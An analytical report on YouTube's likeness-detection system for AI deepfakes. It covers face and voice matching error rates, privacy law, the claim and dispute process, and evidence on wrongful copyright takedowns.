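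A false match occurs when images of two different people score above the threshold, and a missed match occurs when two images of one person score below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones. The scores are not probabilities, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that the match is right. Each developer also uses its own scale.

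The two methods give different results for the same uploads:

| Upload | File matching | Likeness matching, if the person has enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Recompressed copy of a registered clip | Match | Match |
| New fake of the person | No match | Match, if the fake is a good one |
| Further copy of a fake already reported | Match, if the platform keeps its hash | Match |
| Genuine new interview with the person | No match | Match |
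| Cloned voice over unrelated pictures | No match | Match only if the system compares voices |
| Identical twin | No match | Often a false match |

### Error rates for faces and voices

Face recognition is now very accurate on good photographs. In NIST's one-to-one tests, which check whether software can tell if two pictures show the same person, an algorithm ranked 112th out of more than 350 missed 1.08% of true matches between border photographs, at a threshold giving one false match per million comparisons, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

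Finding enrolled people in uploads is harder, because the software compares each face with a whole gallery of templates. According to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), one of the best results in NIST's July 2024 report came from the Japanese company NEC. Its algorithm missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, while giving a false alarm in one of every thousand searches for people not in the gallery. Grother describes adding a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people. Current algorithms ranked it first when he searched with a 2014 picture of himself in full profile.

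These tests use pictures of real people, many of them taken at borders, in visa offices or by the police. They don't measure how often a matcher recognises a synthetic version of someone, and uploads vary far more in quality than the test pictures. Grother attributes the remaining errors mainly to very poor images, long-term ageing, children and injuries. Ageing matters for replicas that make a performer look young again or that use a childhood photograph. One 2024 algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when the reference picture dated from their early teens and the search came ten years later.

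Blurry video can cause false matches as well as missed ones. Grother shows that comparing very small faces, such as one of 32 by 24 pixels, can produce high scores for different people. Both kinds of error also increase when faces are turned away from the camera. A system that accepts every tiny background face could therefore wrongly flag strangers, so it needs a minimum image quality as well as a score threshold.

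Lookalikes cause false matches that a stricter threshold may not remove. About 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins, and software can score their faces as if they belonged to one person. Apple warns that Face ID is more likely to confuse twins and siblings who look alike. Grother thinks human reviewers may do better than software on twins and siblings if the pictures are good enough. People may also do better than software at recognizing faces they know well, which is a reason to let enrolled people review their own matches, as YouTube does.

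False match rates also vary by demographic group. NIST tested one algorithm at a single threshold, meant to give about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. Comparisons between different Polish men aged 20 to 35 gave a false match about once in 16,000, and comparisons between different Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72. The photos were good frontal portraits, so better cameras would not solve the problem. NIST attributes the differences to training data that lacks diversity and to training that doesn't aim for equal false match rates. Some algorithms do much better, and NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the highest false match rate. A platform that did this with one threshold for everyone would miss more replicas of people in the other groups.

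The published evidence on voices is less useful here. NIST's latest speaker evaluation, in 2024, tested systems from 11 teams on finding a target person in audio, video or both. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) found that combining voice and face worked significantly better than either alone. That is encouraging for videos that show the speaker's face, but it doesn't help with a cloned song that shows no face. Enrolment recordings need not be long, since some systems did better with three ten-second clips than with three one-minute ones. *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Singer, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) examined how results varied with the language, the source of the audio and the presence of several speakers, all of which vary widely on a video platform.

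For a rough comparison, the widely used voice model ECAPA-TDNN had an equal error rate of about 0.9% in 2020 on VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity interviews from YouTube. With the threshold set so that both error rates were equal, it wrongly matched nearly one in a hundred pairs of recordings from different people and missed nearly one in a hundred pairs from the same person. Newer models have improved on this, but the gap to one false match in a million is still large. A voice matcher strict enough to search a whole platform would probably miss many more people than a face matcher. These tests also used speech, and singing changes a voice considerably.

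### Small error rates at platform scale

Even a very low false match rate can produce regular false alarms when a system makes many comparisons. In an example from NIST, a casino checks visitors against a list of 500 known cheats, using software that makes one false match per million comparisons. Each innocent visitor is compared with all 500 and so has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match. With 10,000 visitors a day, staff can expect about five false alarms daily, and they can check each one in person.

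A video platform checks many more faces against a longer list. YouTube reports that users upload an average of over 20 million videos a day. If each upload shows one face and one million people have enrolled, the system makes 20 trillion comparisons a day. For simplicity, this example also assumes that almost none of the faces belong to enrolled people and that every comparison has the same independent chance of error.

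| False match rate | False matches per day | Uploads with at least one | False matches per enrolled person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 20 million | About 12.6 million | 20 a day |
| 1 in 100 million | 200,000 | About 199,000 | One every 5 days |
| 1 in a billion | 20,000 | About 20,000 | One every 50 days |

The third column uses NIST's formula for the chance that a search produces any false match, 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ, where FMR is the false match rate and N is the number of people enrolled. At an FMR of one in a million, most uploads on the platform would wrongly match somebody. At one in a billion, an enrolled person could easily review the false matches.

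These assumptions are crude. Many uploads show no face, others show a crowd, and software that checks many frames has more chances to make a mistake. However, NIST notes that some search algorithms keep their false alarm rate roughly constant as the gallery grows. The best software can also reach the lowest row under good conditions. NEC's rate of one false alarm per thousand searches, applied to 20 million uploads, also gives 20,000 false alarms a day, but the software would probably miss more matches on shaky phone footage.

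The share of matches that are wrong matters more than the total number of false matches. A total of 20,000 a day is small compared with the more than four million claims a day that Content ID partners made in late 2022. But if 2,000 uploads a day contained replicas of enrolled people and the system found them all, the false matches would still outnumber them ten to one, and automatic blocking would mostly hit videos of someone other than the matched person. A match like this can justify showing a video to the enrolled person, but it is weak grounds for taking the video down.

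### Three questions about every match

A good matcher will find famous people in news reports, fan clips and their own uploads, so even a correct match does not mean that a video is a replica. A likeness system has to determine whether a video contains the person's likeness, whether it is synthetic, and whether the person authorised it. Similarity scores help only with identifying the person.

Deepfake detectors try to identify fakes by looking for traces that generation or editing leaves in a file. Researchers usually score them by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Many detectors score close to 1 on academic test sets, but those sets often contain older fakes made with a few known tools.

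*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, collected during 2024 from social media and from users of a deepfake-detection platform. The material came from 88 websites and covered 52 languages. Compared with earlier benchmarks, the AUC of leading open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Commercial detectors and models retrained on the new data did better, but neither matched the accuracy of human forensic analysts. The collection may be harder than ordinary uploads because the platform's users presumably submitted items they already found suspicious, but that probably makes it a suitable test for detectors used on disputed videos.

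The gap had not closed by 2026. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), a July paper that presents a new detection system, reviews the evidence since then. No commercial system had reached 90% accuracy on the 2024 collection. On Chameleon, a set of AI-made images that had fooled people, the best detectors performed little better than chance. In a benchmark by the identity-checking company Sumsub, simple changes to image quality defeated most open-source detectors. The paper also cites similar weaknesses in audits of commercial tools on real political deepfakes and in blinded tests of public detection sites. The new system's developers have an interest in showing that existing detectors fall short, but the results come from several independent groups.

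A likely reason is that detectors learn the traces of particular generators. Grother describes this in software that looks for morphs, which are passport photographs that blend two faces. The software can work well on morphs from a tool it has trained on, but does not generalise to new methods. Comparing the suspect picture with a trusted live photograph is more reliable, because software can then look for differences in identity. A platform could check for crude face swaps in a similar way, using the enrolled person's reference pictures, but this would not help with a good replica, which is made to look exactly like the person.

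A detector that is 90% accurate would be too unreliable to use alone. Suppose a system correctly finds 100,000 videos of enrolled people in a day, and 2,000 of them are synthetic. A detector that correctly classifies 90% of both synthetic and genuine videos would catch 1,800 of the synthetic ones and wrongly flag 9,800 genuine ones. Fewer than one in six flagged videos would be synthetic.

Detecting synthetic media is also a poor way to identify replicas, because a genuine interview may have AI noise reduction, a beauty filter or automatic dubbing into another language. A detector may correctly flag the file as AI-processed even though the person said everything in it. Moderators would still have to decide whether the changes materially alter what the person did.

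No detector, however accurate, can tell from a file alone whether its use is authorised. If an actor licenses a replica for an advertisement, the agency may upload the video and a scammer may then post an identical copy from another account. Software that examines only the file must give the same result for both, although only the agency's upload is authorised. The licence may also expire without any change to the file.

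Permission depends on what people agreed, and the evidence for it is in contracts, messages and people's memories. In the Lovo case, Paul Lehrman's best evidence about permitted uses was a chat on Fiverr, which nobody could have recovered from the audio. A file could carry a signed label stating that the person consented, but somebody would have to check the signer's authority and whether the consent still stands. Platforms can reduce this work by keeping a list of approved accounts or licences, but the list is separate from the file and someone has to keep it up to date.

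Some replicas, such as those used in satire, may also need no permission. Copyright has a similar difficulty with fair use. But a Content ID match at least shows that the upload contains something from the owner's file, while a likeness match shows only that somebody in the video resembles an enrolled person.

### Scanning everyone to find a few

To find enrolled people, a system has to compute an embedding for every face it checks, because it cannot identify a face before comparing it. With the figures above, protecting one million people means scanning up to 20 million faces a day, including those of bystanders, children and people who have never used the platform. Content ID also scans every upload, but a song's fingerprint does not identify anybody in the video.

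The privacy risk depends partly on what the platform keeps. It can compute an embedding, compare it and delete it immediately if nothing matches. If it stores the embeddings, it has a searchable record of who appeared in which videos, which would interest both police and stalkers. Running a deepfake detector first and matching only the suspicious videos would reduce the number of people identified, but the system would miss any fake the detector missed.

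The best-known American law on the subject is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which covers voiceprints and scans of face geometry. Before collecting either, a company must tell people in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. People can sue without proving any injury beyond the violation itself, and can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action over its feature that suggested whom to tag in photographs.

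Enrolled people can easily sign a release, but strangers in the background cannot. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), Clayton Zellmer had no Facebook account, but friends uploaded pictures of him, and Facebook computed a "face signature" from each face to compare with its users' templates. The Ninth Circuit rejected the lower court's view that the Act could not sensibly protect non-users, but ruled for Meta because, on the evidence, the signatures could not be used to identify anyone. The ruling helps platforms that delete embeddings immediately and weakens the position of those that keep them. Illinois courts may disagree, since this is a federal court's reading of a state law.

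EU law regulates the scan itself more strictly. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a photograph becomes biometric data when someone processes it by technical means that allow unique identification. Article 9 prohibits processing such data to identify people uniquely unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, discusses a similar system in its guidelines on video devices. In its example, a hotel uses cameras to recognise VIP guests who have consented. The board considers the system unlawful unless every other guest whose face it scans has also consented.

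Enrolled performers are like the VIPs in the hotel example, and everyone else in an upload is like the other guests. The example gives little support to the argument that instant deletion makes a platform's system different. The exception for data that people have clearly made public themselves would not cover a bystander in somebody else's video. A member state could authorise the scanning by law for reasons of substantial public interest, with safeguards. But it could not order platforms to search all uploads, because the Digital Services Act forbids general monitoring obligations.

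The EU's AI Act may add further duties because it classes systems that identify people remotely, without their active involvement, as high-risk. EU negotiators have provisionally agreed to postpone the high-risk rules, according to Biometric Update. Data-protection rules already apply, and they leave platforms operating in Europe with a difficult choice between finding a legal basis for scanning people who never enrolled and limiting matching to videos that somebody has already reported.

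## How YouTube handles likeness claims, from enrolment to dispute

YouTube's likeness detection covers only people who enrol, checks only new uploads, and leaves the decision on each match to humans. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* describes it as working "similarly to Content ID, but for likeness". The comparison is fair for the search, since both systems check new uploads against references that somebody has supplied. After a match, Content ID applies the policy the owner chose in advance, while the likeness system shows the video to the enrolled person and takes no action until that person gives instructions.

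YouTube began accepting privacy complaints about AI-made imitations in 2024, before it introduced likeness matching, so people had to find the imitations themselves. Amjad Hanif, the company's vice-president for creator products, told Axios that the matching technology would "scale that protection" (*YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators*, 2025).

Those complaints are made under YouTube's own privacy guidelines, which apply worldwide, even to videos that break no local privacy law. An enrolled person therefore doesn't need any of the legal rights that vary widely between Tennessee, California and Denmark. But neither side gets the protections of section 512. The uploader can't file a counter-notice that forces the complainant to sue to keep the video down, and YouTube can change the guidelines at any time.

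### Enrolment

To enrol, an adult who owns or manages a channel goes to YouTube Studio, the site for running channels, and agrees to let YouTube use biometric technology to search for their likeness. They then supply a government photo ID and a short selfie video, which YouTube says can take up to five days to check. Everyone who appears on camera has to enrol separately, and members of a team that shares one Google account may fail the check because the account's payment profile has only one person's name on it.

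YouTube asks enrolled people for proof of identity, whereas copyright claimants only have to declare their authority. That proof is good evidence of whose face it is, but YouTube can't tell from it which uses the person has already licensed, and the company has no register of licences to check.

YouTube builds the face template from the selfie video and from images of the person in their own uploads. It keeps the selfie video, legal name and template for up to three years after the person last signed in, and deletes all three if the person leaves the programme. Information from the ID stays in the person's payment profile until they delete it. A separate, optional setting lets YouTube use face and voice templates to improve its detection models. YouTube says it does not train its generative AI on enrolment data without consent, but some performers may still hesitate to give a face scan to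 a company that also makes generative AI.

### One scan per upload

The system searches each new upload once for enrolled faces and does not go back to older videos (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*). Many people will enrol only after finding a fake of themselves, so they still have to look for any others that predate their enrolment and report each one through the ordinary complaint form. YouTube recommends the same form for fakes that the software misses.

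The scan covers everyone in a video, including children. YouTube says it immediately discards the data for faces that match no enrolled person, and that it cannot identify those people. It relies on consent to process enrolled people's data and on "legitimate interests" for everyone else. Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions to the EU's ban on biometric identification, so YouTube's position in Europe seems to depend on the argument that a scan does not identify anyone if the data is discarded at once. Similar reasoning helped Meta in *Zellmer*, but the European regulators' hotel example supports the opposite conclusion. The tool is not available in every country.

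Matches appear in a list marked "For review", which the enrolled person can filter by a video's views or a channel's subscribers. The person's channel managers and editors can review the list on their behalf. YouTube warns that the list may include the person's real face, for example in short clips of their videos that other channels have uploaded. The enrolled person therefore has to make the first judgement about whether a video is synthetic.

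### Three choices and a review

For each match, the enrolled person can do one of three things:

- submit a likeness removal request, which YouTube treats as a privacy complaint;
- submit a copyright removal request, if the video reuses footage they own;
- move the match to an archive, which leaves the video online and lets them complain later.

Members of YouTube's operations team review likeness requests. They may see a screenshot from the selfie video, to help them recognise the person. The privacy guidelines of YouTube list what they consider:

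- whether the content is altered or synthetic;
- whether the uploader disclosed this to viewers;
- whether others can uniquely identify the person;
- whether the content is realistic;
- whether it contains parody, satire or other public-interest value;
- whether it shows a well-known person in sensitive behaviour, such as committing a crime or endorsing a product or a political candidate.

YouTube doesn't say how much weight each factor carries, and they can conflict. Suppose someone makes a realistic video of a senator endorsing a ridiculous product as a joke about her donors. The realism and the fake endorsement favour removal, but the satire favours leaving it up. Labelling the video as AI-made helps the uploader a little, since disclosure is one of the factors, but YouTube also states that a label doesn't "allow you to use someone's likeness without permission".

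The identifiability test requires more than a match. Other people must be able to recognise the person, and a fleeting image or a first name without context probably isn't enough. A high similarity score for a face in the background would therefore not justify removal.

YouTube itself decides likeness claims, which is arguably fairer than Content ID, where the claimant decides the uploader's dispute. This is also harder, because YouTube has to make its own judgement about satire and public interest. It refuses some requests and tells the person by email. PPC Land's *YouTube expands likeness detection to politicians and journalists* points out that a video can still be removed under other rules after a refusal.

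The uploader may get a chance to fix the video first by trimming it or blurring a face. Making it private isn't enough, because the uploader could make it public again. When this route opened in 2024, uploaders had 48 hours to act, according to Music Business Worldwide's *You can now make takedown requests for AI-generated YouTube videos*. Under the current guidelines, YouTube "may" allow time, with no set number of hours. That discretion is useful against scams that do their damage within hours, but it leaves a satirist with a topical video less certain how much warning to expect.

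### The Claims menu

In August 2026 YouTube renamed the "Copyright" menu on each video's details page "Claims", and uploaders now see Content ID claims and likeness claims together there. YouTube's *What is a claim?* now uses the word for copyright removal requests, copyright claims and likeness claims. Copyright removal requests are a legal procedure, while YouTube created the other two itself.

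Rijo reported that the announcement did not change the underlying policies. But it presented together two kinds of claim that leave uploaders with very different options. An uploader who receives a copyright claim on a song can mute the song, replace it, cut the segment or, in some cases, share the revenue. A likeness claim can block the video completely, and the uploader can only accept the block or dispute it.

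The penalty is lighter than for copyright, though. A valid likeness claim brings no copyright or Community Guidelines strike, and Social Media Today quotes YouTube's assurance that it "will not negatively impact your channel's overall standing, health, or features". In its privacy guidelines, YouTube still warns uploaders not to post another version of a removed video and says that it suspends accounts that violate people's privacy, but it sets no fixed number of violations comparable to copyright's three strikes.

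An uploader who disputes a likeness claim chooses one of four categories. The last column is a judgement about how each kind of dispute could be decided, since YouTube has published little on this.

| Category | What the uploader asserts | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Consent | The person gave documented permission | A signed licence that covers this use and is still in force |
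| Parody, Satire, or Public Interest | The video transforms the likeness for comedy, criticism or news | A reviewer's judgement |
| Content Not Altered or Made with AI | The recording is authentic and unedited | The original footage, with detection software as weak support |
| Claimed Content Doesn't Appear | The person's face or voice is not in the video | Comparison with the enrolled person's reference pictures or recordings |

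The fourth category is for mistakes by the matching software, and should be the easiest to check, except in cases involving twins or close lookalikes. The third covers recordings with "no synthetic modifications", so a real interview with AI noise reduction or dubbing may not qualify. The uploader would then have to claim consent or public interest, even though their actual objection is that the video is real.

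YouTube reserves the final decision on whether a video violates its privacy guidelines. It did not announce a deadline for reviewing disputes, or disclose whether a human reviews every one or how many succeed. Content ID, by contrast, gives claimants published deadlines for answering disputes and appeals. Rijo recalls reports from November 2025 of creators whose appeals YouTube rejected within minutes. Those complaints predate the new categories, so they are weak evidence about likeness disputes, but they explain why uploaders might want a published deadline.

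The change also affects complainants, because an uploader can now see who filed a likeness claim and whose likeness the system detected. The two names may differ, since a representative can file for somebody else. Yet YouTube promises in its privacy guidelines not to share a complainant's name with the person who posted the video. Perhaps the promise now covers only complaints made outside the claims system, but YouTube should make that clear. Being named does little harm to a film star who objects to a deepfake, but it might deter someone whose stalker made the video from complaining at all.

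Neither side can settle a likeness claim with money. YouTube's new tool for singing voices has the same limit. But Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's dealings with record labels, told Flynn (2026) in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* that control comes first and "may lead to future opportunities". A revenue option would give some singers a reason to leave imitations online, but it would also lead to the disputes over ownership and revenue splits that Content ID already has.

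### One creator and three videos

Suppose a woman with a popular fitness channel enrols, and the following week her review list contains three videos.

In the first, a realistic copy of her recommends a slimming pill that she has never heard of, and she submits a likeness removal request. Nearly every factor favours removal, because the video is synthetic and realistic, her followers would recognise her, and it shows her endorsing a product. If YouTube blocks the video, the uploader could dispute the claim by asserting consent, but would need documents to prove it. She may also be able to use YouTube's *Impersonation policy*, which prohibits using a person's AI-generated likeness to imply falsely that they authorise a channel's content. If the seller posts the advertisement again from another account, the system will scan that upload too, but she will have to make another request.

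The second video is a sketch in which a folding chair defeats her AI double. The maker has labelled it as AI. She can archive it, which takes a few seconds. If she asks for removal, the reviewer has to weigh the realism of the double against the parody and the label, and YouTube will probably leave the video up. If YouTube blocks it anyway, the maker can dispute the claim as parody, but YouTube has not published a timeframe for answering. A crude cartoon would be an easier case, because the guidelines require a realistic imitation.

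The third is a ten-minute piece of her own workout video on a stranger's channel. YouTube will not remove genuine footage as a likeness violation. She can file a copyright removal request if she owns the footage and has considered fair use. If the uploader sent a counter-notice, she would have to go to court to keep the video down. If the clip came from a television interview she gave, the broadcaster would probably own it, and she would have no likeness or copyright claim.

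Someone who copies a woman's workout video gets a copyright strike, but someone who makes a fake of her to sell pills gets no strike under the likeness rules. YouTube can punish the seller for impersonation or fraud, but only if someone invokes those rules. The difference comes from the law rather than from any view of which act is worse. Section 512 requires platforms to have a policy against repeat infringers, and no comparable law yet requires one for replicas.

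### Who can use it, and who cannot

YouTube started developing the tool in 2024 with Creative Artists Agency, which represents actors and athletes, and announced the partnership that December. It named its first creator testers, among them MrBeast and the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee, in April 2025. It then widened access in stages:

| Date | What YouTube added |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Creators in the Partner Program, which shares advertising revenue with channels |
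| March 2026 | A pilot group of government officials, political candidates and journalists |
| April 2026 | Entertainers represented by talent agencies and management companies |
| May 2026 | All creators aged 18 or over |
| September 2026 | Voice matching, announced as an addition to face matching |
| December 2026 | Simulated singing voices, for artists who opt in |

YouTube would not tell Axios who was in the March pilot, even when asked about President Trump (*YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*, 2026). According to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026), entertainers no longer need a channel to enrol. Other adults still need one.

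Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, describes the September addition of voice as an extra layer meant to make matches more accurate. Stout (2026), in *Made on YouTube 2026*, lists it as still to come, so YouTube may have announced it some time before creators could use it. If voice only supports face matching, the system will still miss a cloned narrator over stock pictures, the kind of replica Paul Lehrman found. The December tool searches for voices without faces, but only for singers, and YouTube has just begun to roll it out.

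Minors cannot enrol. The system scans their faces in other people's videos but does not look for fakes of them. A parent or guardian can file a privacy complaint, but only after someone finds the video. YouTube may exclude minors because storing children's face templates carries its own risks. An adult who signs up a child could also be mistaken or acting in bad faith. Still, a 16-year-old with a large following gets much less help than an 18-year-old with the same problem.

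Enrolment requires a selfie video, so no one can be enrolled after death, but close family members can file complaints on a dead person's behalf, one video at a time. Companies cannot file privacy complaints, though a person's legal representative can. A record label that owned an exclusive right in a singer's voice under Tennessee's law would therefore have to act as the singer's representative. In effect, YouTube treats the right as one that stays with the person and that agents can enforce, at least within its own system.

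### Why there have been few removals

There is little public information about the tool's results. eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* reports that when YouTube opened the tool to entertainers in April 2026, it had described the removals so far as "very small". YouTube's help pages give no totals for people enrolled, matches found, requests made or requests refused, whereas its transparency report counts copyright claims in the hundreds of millions. YouTube's description also predates voice matching, the new Claims menu and the opening to all adult creators, so it covers a smaller group than can enrol today.

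A low number of removals could mean that the system works well or that it hardly works, and YouTube's published remark is consistent with both. Suppose 1,000 matches lead to ten removals. Perhaps 900 were genuine clips, 90 were harmless fan videos and ten were harmful fakes, all of which YouTube took down. Or perhaps 200 were harmful fakes, the people in them complained about 40, and YouTube refused 30 of those complaints.

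The best-supported explanation is that most matches are harmless or genuine. YouTube warns that real footage will appear in the list, and popular creators often appear in reaction videos, compilations and news clips. Harmful fakes of any one person are probably rare unless the person is famous, and YouTube tells creators that a short or empty list is normal.

Tolerance probably explains some of it too. A parody or a fan's tribute can bring a creator new viewers, and archiving it avoids a public quarrel with fans. The Content ID figures don't show that people are as tolerant of replicas as copyright owners are of claimed videos. Owners chose to leave more than 90% of those videos online, but they earned money from them, while a person who leaves a replica online is not paid.

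The third possibility is that the process puts people off. Requesting a removal is fairly easy once somebody has enrolled, and YouTube fills in their legal name on the form. Enrolling is harder, because it requires an ID, a selfie video and consent to biometric processing. People put off by these requirements never see a match, so even complete removal statistics would not reflect their problems. The early participants tended to be well-known people, some with managers and agencies, whom paperwork deters least. Deterrence therefore seems a weak explanation for the low figure in April, but a more serious concern for the adults who have been able to join since May.

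Some fakes will also disappear without a likeness request, because YouTube can remove a scam or an impersonating channel under its other rules. YouTube could test most of these explanations by checking how many matches people archive, how many they never open, how many they ask it to remove and how many of those requests it refuses. It presumably already has these numbers. A large share of unopened matches would suggest that the review list is too much work. If YouTube refuses a large share of requests, that would suggest that reviewers and enrolled people disagree about what counts as harm.

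## How often copyright systems remove lawful material, and what that implies for likeness claims

YouTube publishes no error rate for likeness claims, so nobody outside the company knows how many of its few removals were correct. The nearest evidence comes from copyright, where researchers have been checking takedown requests since the early 2000s. They have measured how many requests are faulty, how often platforms act on faulty requests, and how often the affected uploaders object. Lawful material usually stays offline only when a request is faulty, the platform acts on it, and the uploader doesn't object, so none of these figures alone is the rate of wrongful removal, although people often quote them that way.

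### How many requests are faulty

For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield used Lumen, an archive to which Google and a few other companies send the takedown requests they receive. It held more than 108 million requests for May to October 2013, 99.8% of which asked Google to remove links from its web search results. They and a team of law students checked a random sample of 1,826 by hand.

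In 4.2% of the sampled requests, the targeted page plainly did not contain the work named. One request about a song by the singer Usher targeted a film called *House of Usher*. Across the whole archive, that rate would mean about 4.5 million misdirected requests in six months, with a margin of error from 2 million to 7 million. Another 28.4% raised other doubts, most often because the sender had not clearly identified the work or the material. Of all requests, 7.3% targeted possible fair uses.

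A doubtful request was not necessarily wrong, and a court might have sided with many of these senders. On the other hand, the reviewers could not examine the targeted material in 26% of cases, often because it was already gone, and they assumed the sender was right in those cases. Google, which has an interest in showing that copyright owners send bad requests, paid for part of the work, though the researchers state that no funder reviewed the methods or results.

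A separate sample of 1,732 requests concerned Google's image search, and these resemble likeness complaints more closely than the web search requests do. Individuals and small businesses sent most of them, targeting blogs, personal websites and social media posts, whereas large companies' software sent most of the web search requests, mainly against file-sharing sites. Serious questions arose about the validity of 70.2% of the image requests. One person, whom the researchers call Ella Miller, had sent 53% of the sample, and none of her complaints was about copyright. Without hers, 36.8% were still questionable, 15.1% seemed to concern something that copyright does not cover, and 11.6% raised a possible fair use defence.

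In *Behind the Scenes of Online Copyright Enforcement*, Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren (2018) used data shared by Urban and colleagues to study takedown requests about Israeli websites. They also found material removed on questionable grounds, and concluded that the procedure is open to misuse when it lacks sufficient legal oversight.

### How readily platforms comply

In 2004 a researcher named Nas posted a text by the Dutch writer Multatuli on a web page stating that the 1871 work was in the public domain. Nas then complained to the hosting companies on behalf of an invented copyright owner. Seven of the ten Dutch providers removed or blocked the page, according to the review of such tests in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022). The test was small and is now old, but Fiala and Husovec report that every later field experiment also found substantial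 over-compliance.

Large companies do not seem to screen requests much more strictly. Fiala and Husovec report that Google removed 58.8% of the links in a sample where about 70% of the requests raised doubts. Even if Google granted every sound request, it must also have granted about two-fifths of the doubtful ones.

Companies' lawyers told Urban and colleagues that platforms remove lawful material because leaving infringing material up is riskier. A platform that leaves infringing material up can face damages of up to $150,000 per work, while one that removes lawful material risks very little because its terms of service usually rule out claims by users. One provider with a careful review board described each decision to reject a notice as "betting the company".

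Parody may be especially affected. Fiala and Husovec cite a 2018 study in which Erickson and Kretschmer tracked whether parodies stayed online. Takedown rates depended on what the rights holders wanted and did not respond to changes in whether copyright law allowed parody.

Wrongful removals on YouTube are harder to measure from outside the company. In *Playing with machines*, Gray and Suzor (2020) applied machine learning to 76.7 million videos to study copyright enforcement on the platform. A study this large can show how enforcement varies between types of video, but it cannot provide a rate of wrongful removal because no one can check the legality of millions of videos by hand.

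Fiala and Husovec also tested whether better incentives would help in a laboratory experiment. Participants playing platforms had to solve a maze against the clock, which stood in for deciding whether an upload was legal. Those playing creators had more time and could pay to object. In the basic game, an objection took effect only a quarter of the time. In another version, creators could take the dispute to an outside body, with fees meant to discourage platforms from wrong removals. This version reduced over-compliance and increased the number of correct decisions without lowering the players' total profits.

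Most of the improvement came from creators who objected. The players acting as platforms became more accurate only on the easier puzzles. A maze is a crude substitute for a legal question, but the result is relevant to likeness disputes because YouTube decides those itself. In the EU, the Digital Services Act now lets users take moderation decisions to certified outside bodies, and the platform pays the fees if the user wins, but American uploaders have no equivalent.

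### What Content ID gets wrong

The best recent evidence on automated claims is an audit in *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from July whose figures may change. The researchers uploaded 15,740 private, blank videos with music soundtracks and recorded which ones Content ID claimed. They had established the legal status of the music in advance, so they could check whether each result was correct.

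| Music | Correct result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 copyrighted commercial recordings | A claim | 54.7% received one |
| 790 freely licensed recordings of old classical works | No claim | 45.4% received one |
| Classical works protected in the EU but not in the US | Claims that exclude the US | 49.1% of claims included the US |

When Content ID claimed a commercial recording, it identified the right work 97.9% of the time. The problems came mostly from information supplied by owners. For example, YouTube does not ask when a copyright expires, so a claim can continue after the work has entered the public domain. In the classical test, however, there was also a matching problem, as Content ID usually recognised the composition but attached the claim to somebody else's recording of it.

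The audit's 45% figure is the share of one kind of lawful upload, old classical music, that attracted a Content ID claim. This music is a difficult case because hundreds of similar recordings exist. The audit did not measure the share of all claims that are wrong, which depends on how many such uploads people make.

### What YouTube's dispute figures measure

YouTube's own evidence is mainly dispute rates. The 2021 and 2024 figures below come from two TorrentFreak articles, *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals* (2021) and *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. The 2025 figures come from Arnórsson and colleagues.

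| Period | Content ID claims | Share disputed | Disputes resolved for the uploader |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | 722 million | 0.5% | 60% |
| 2024 | 2.2 billion | 0.54% of automated claims, 1.13% of manual ones | Over 65% |
| 2025 | About 2.5 billion | 0.51% | 67% |

The last column can overstate the share of disputed claims that were wrong. According to Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, an uploader wins when the claimant either releases the claim or doesn't answer in time. A claim that lapses after 30 days therefore counts as a win for the uploader, even if the claim was valid. Lapses may be very common. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a small 2023 study by Berkowitz in which claimants expressly released eight of 29 disputed claims and let the other 21 expire.

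The figure can also understate errors, because a claimant can reinstate a bad claim, and an uploader who then gives up counts as having lost. Nobody outside YouTube can tell whether 67% is too high or too low as a measure of how often disputed claims were wrong.

Manual claims made up only about 6.9 million of the 2024 total, but uploaders disputed them twice as often as automated ones. People may make more mistakes than the software, or they may handle harder cases, such as short clips and altered audio. A person also decides to make each likeness removal request, so the manual dispute rate is more relevant than the automated one.

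YouTube infers from the low dispute rate that errors are rare, and it describes the dispute process as "real recourse". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued in response to the 2021 figures that creators don't dispute claims because they fear they will get copyright strikes and lose the channel they depend on for a living. One music reviewer told EFF that he accepts every claim rather than spend months fighting, and so loses most or all of the direct income from his videos.

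The numbers alone don't support either reading well. YouTube counts complaints, and EFF relies on creators who came forward with bad experiences. Many claims probably also go undisputed because the uploader has little at stake. Owners monetise most claimed videos, and most people who upload a wedding video were never going to earn anything from it, so they may not notice or care if a mistaken claim puts an advertisement on it.

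### The errors that nobody disputes

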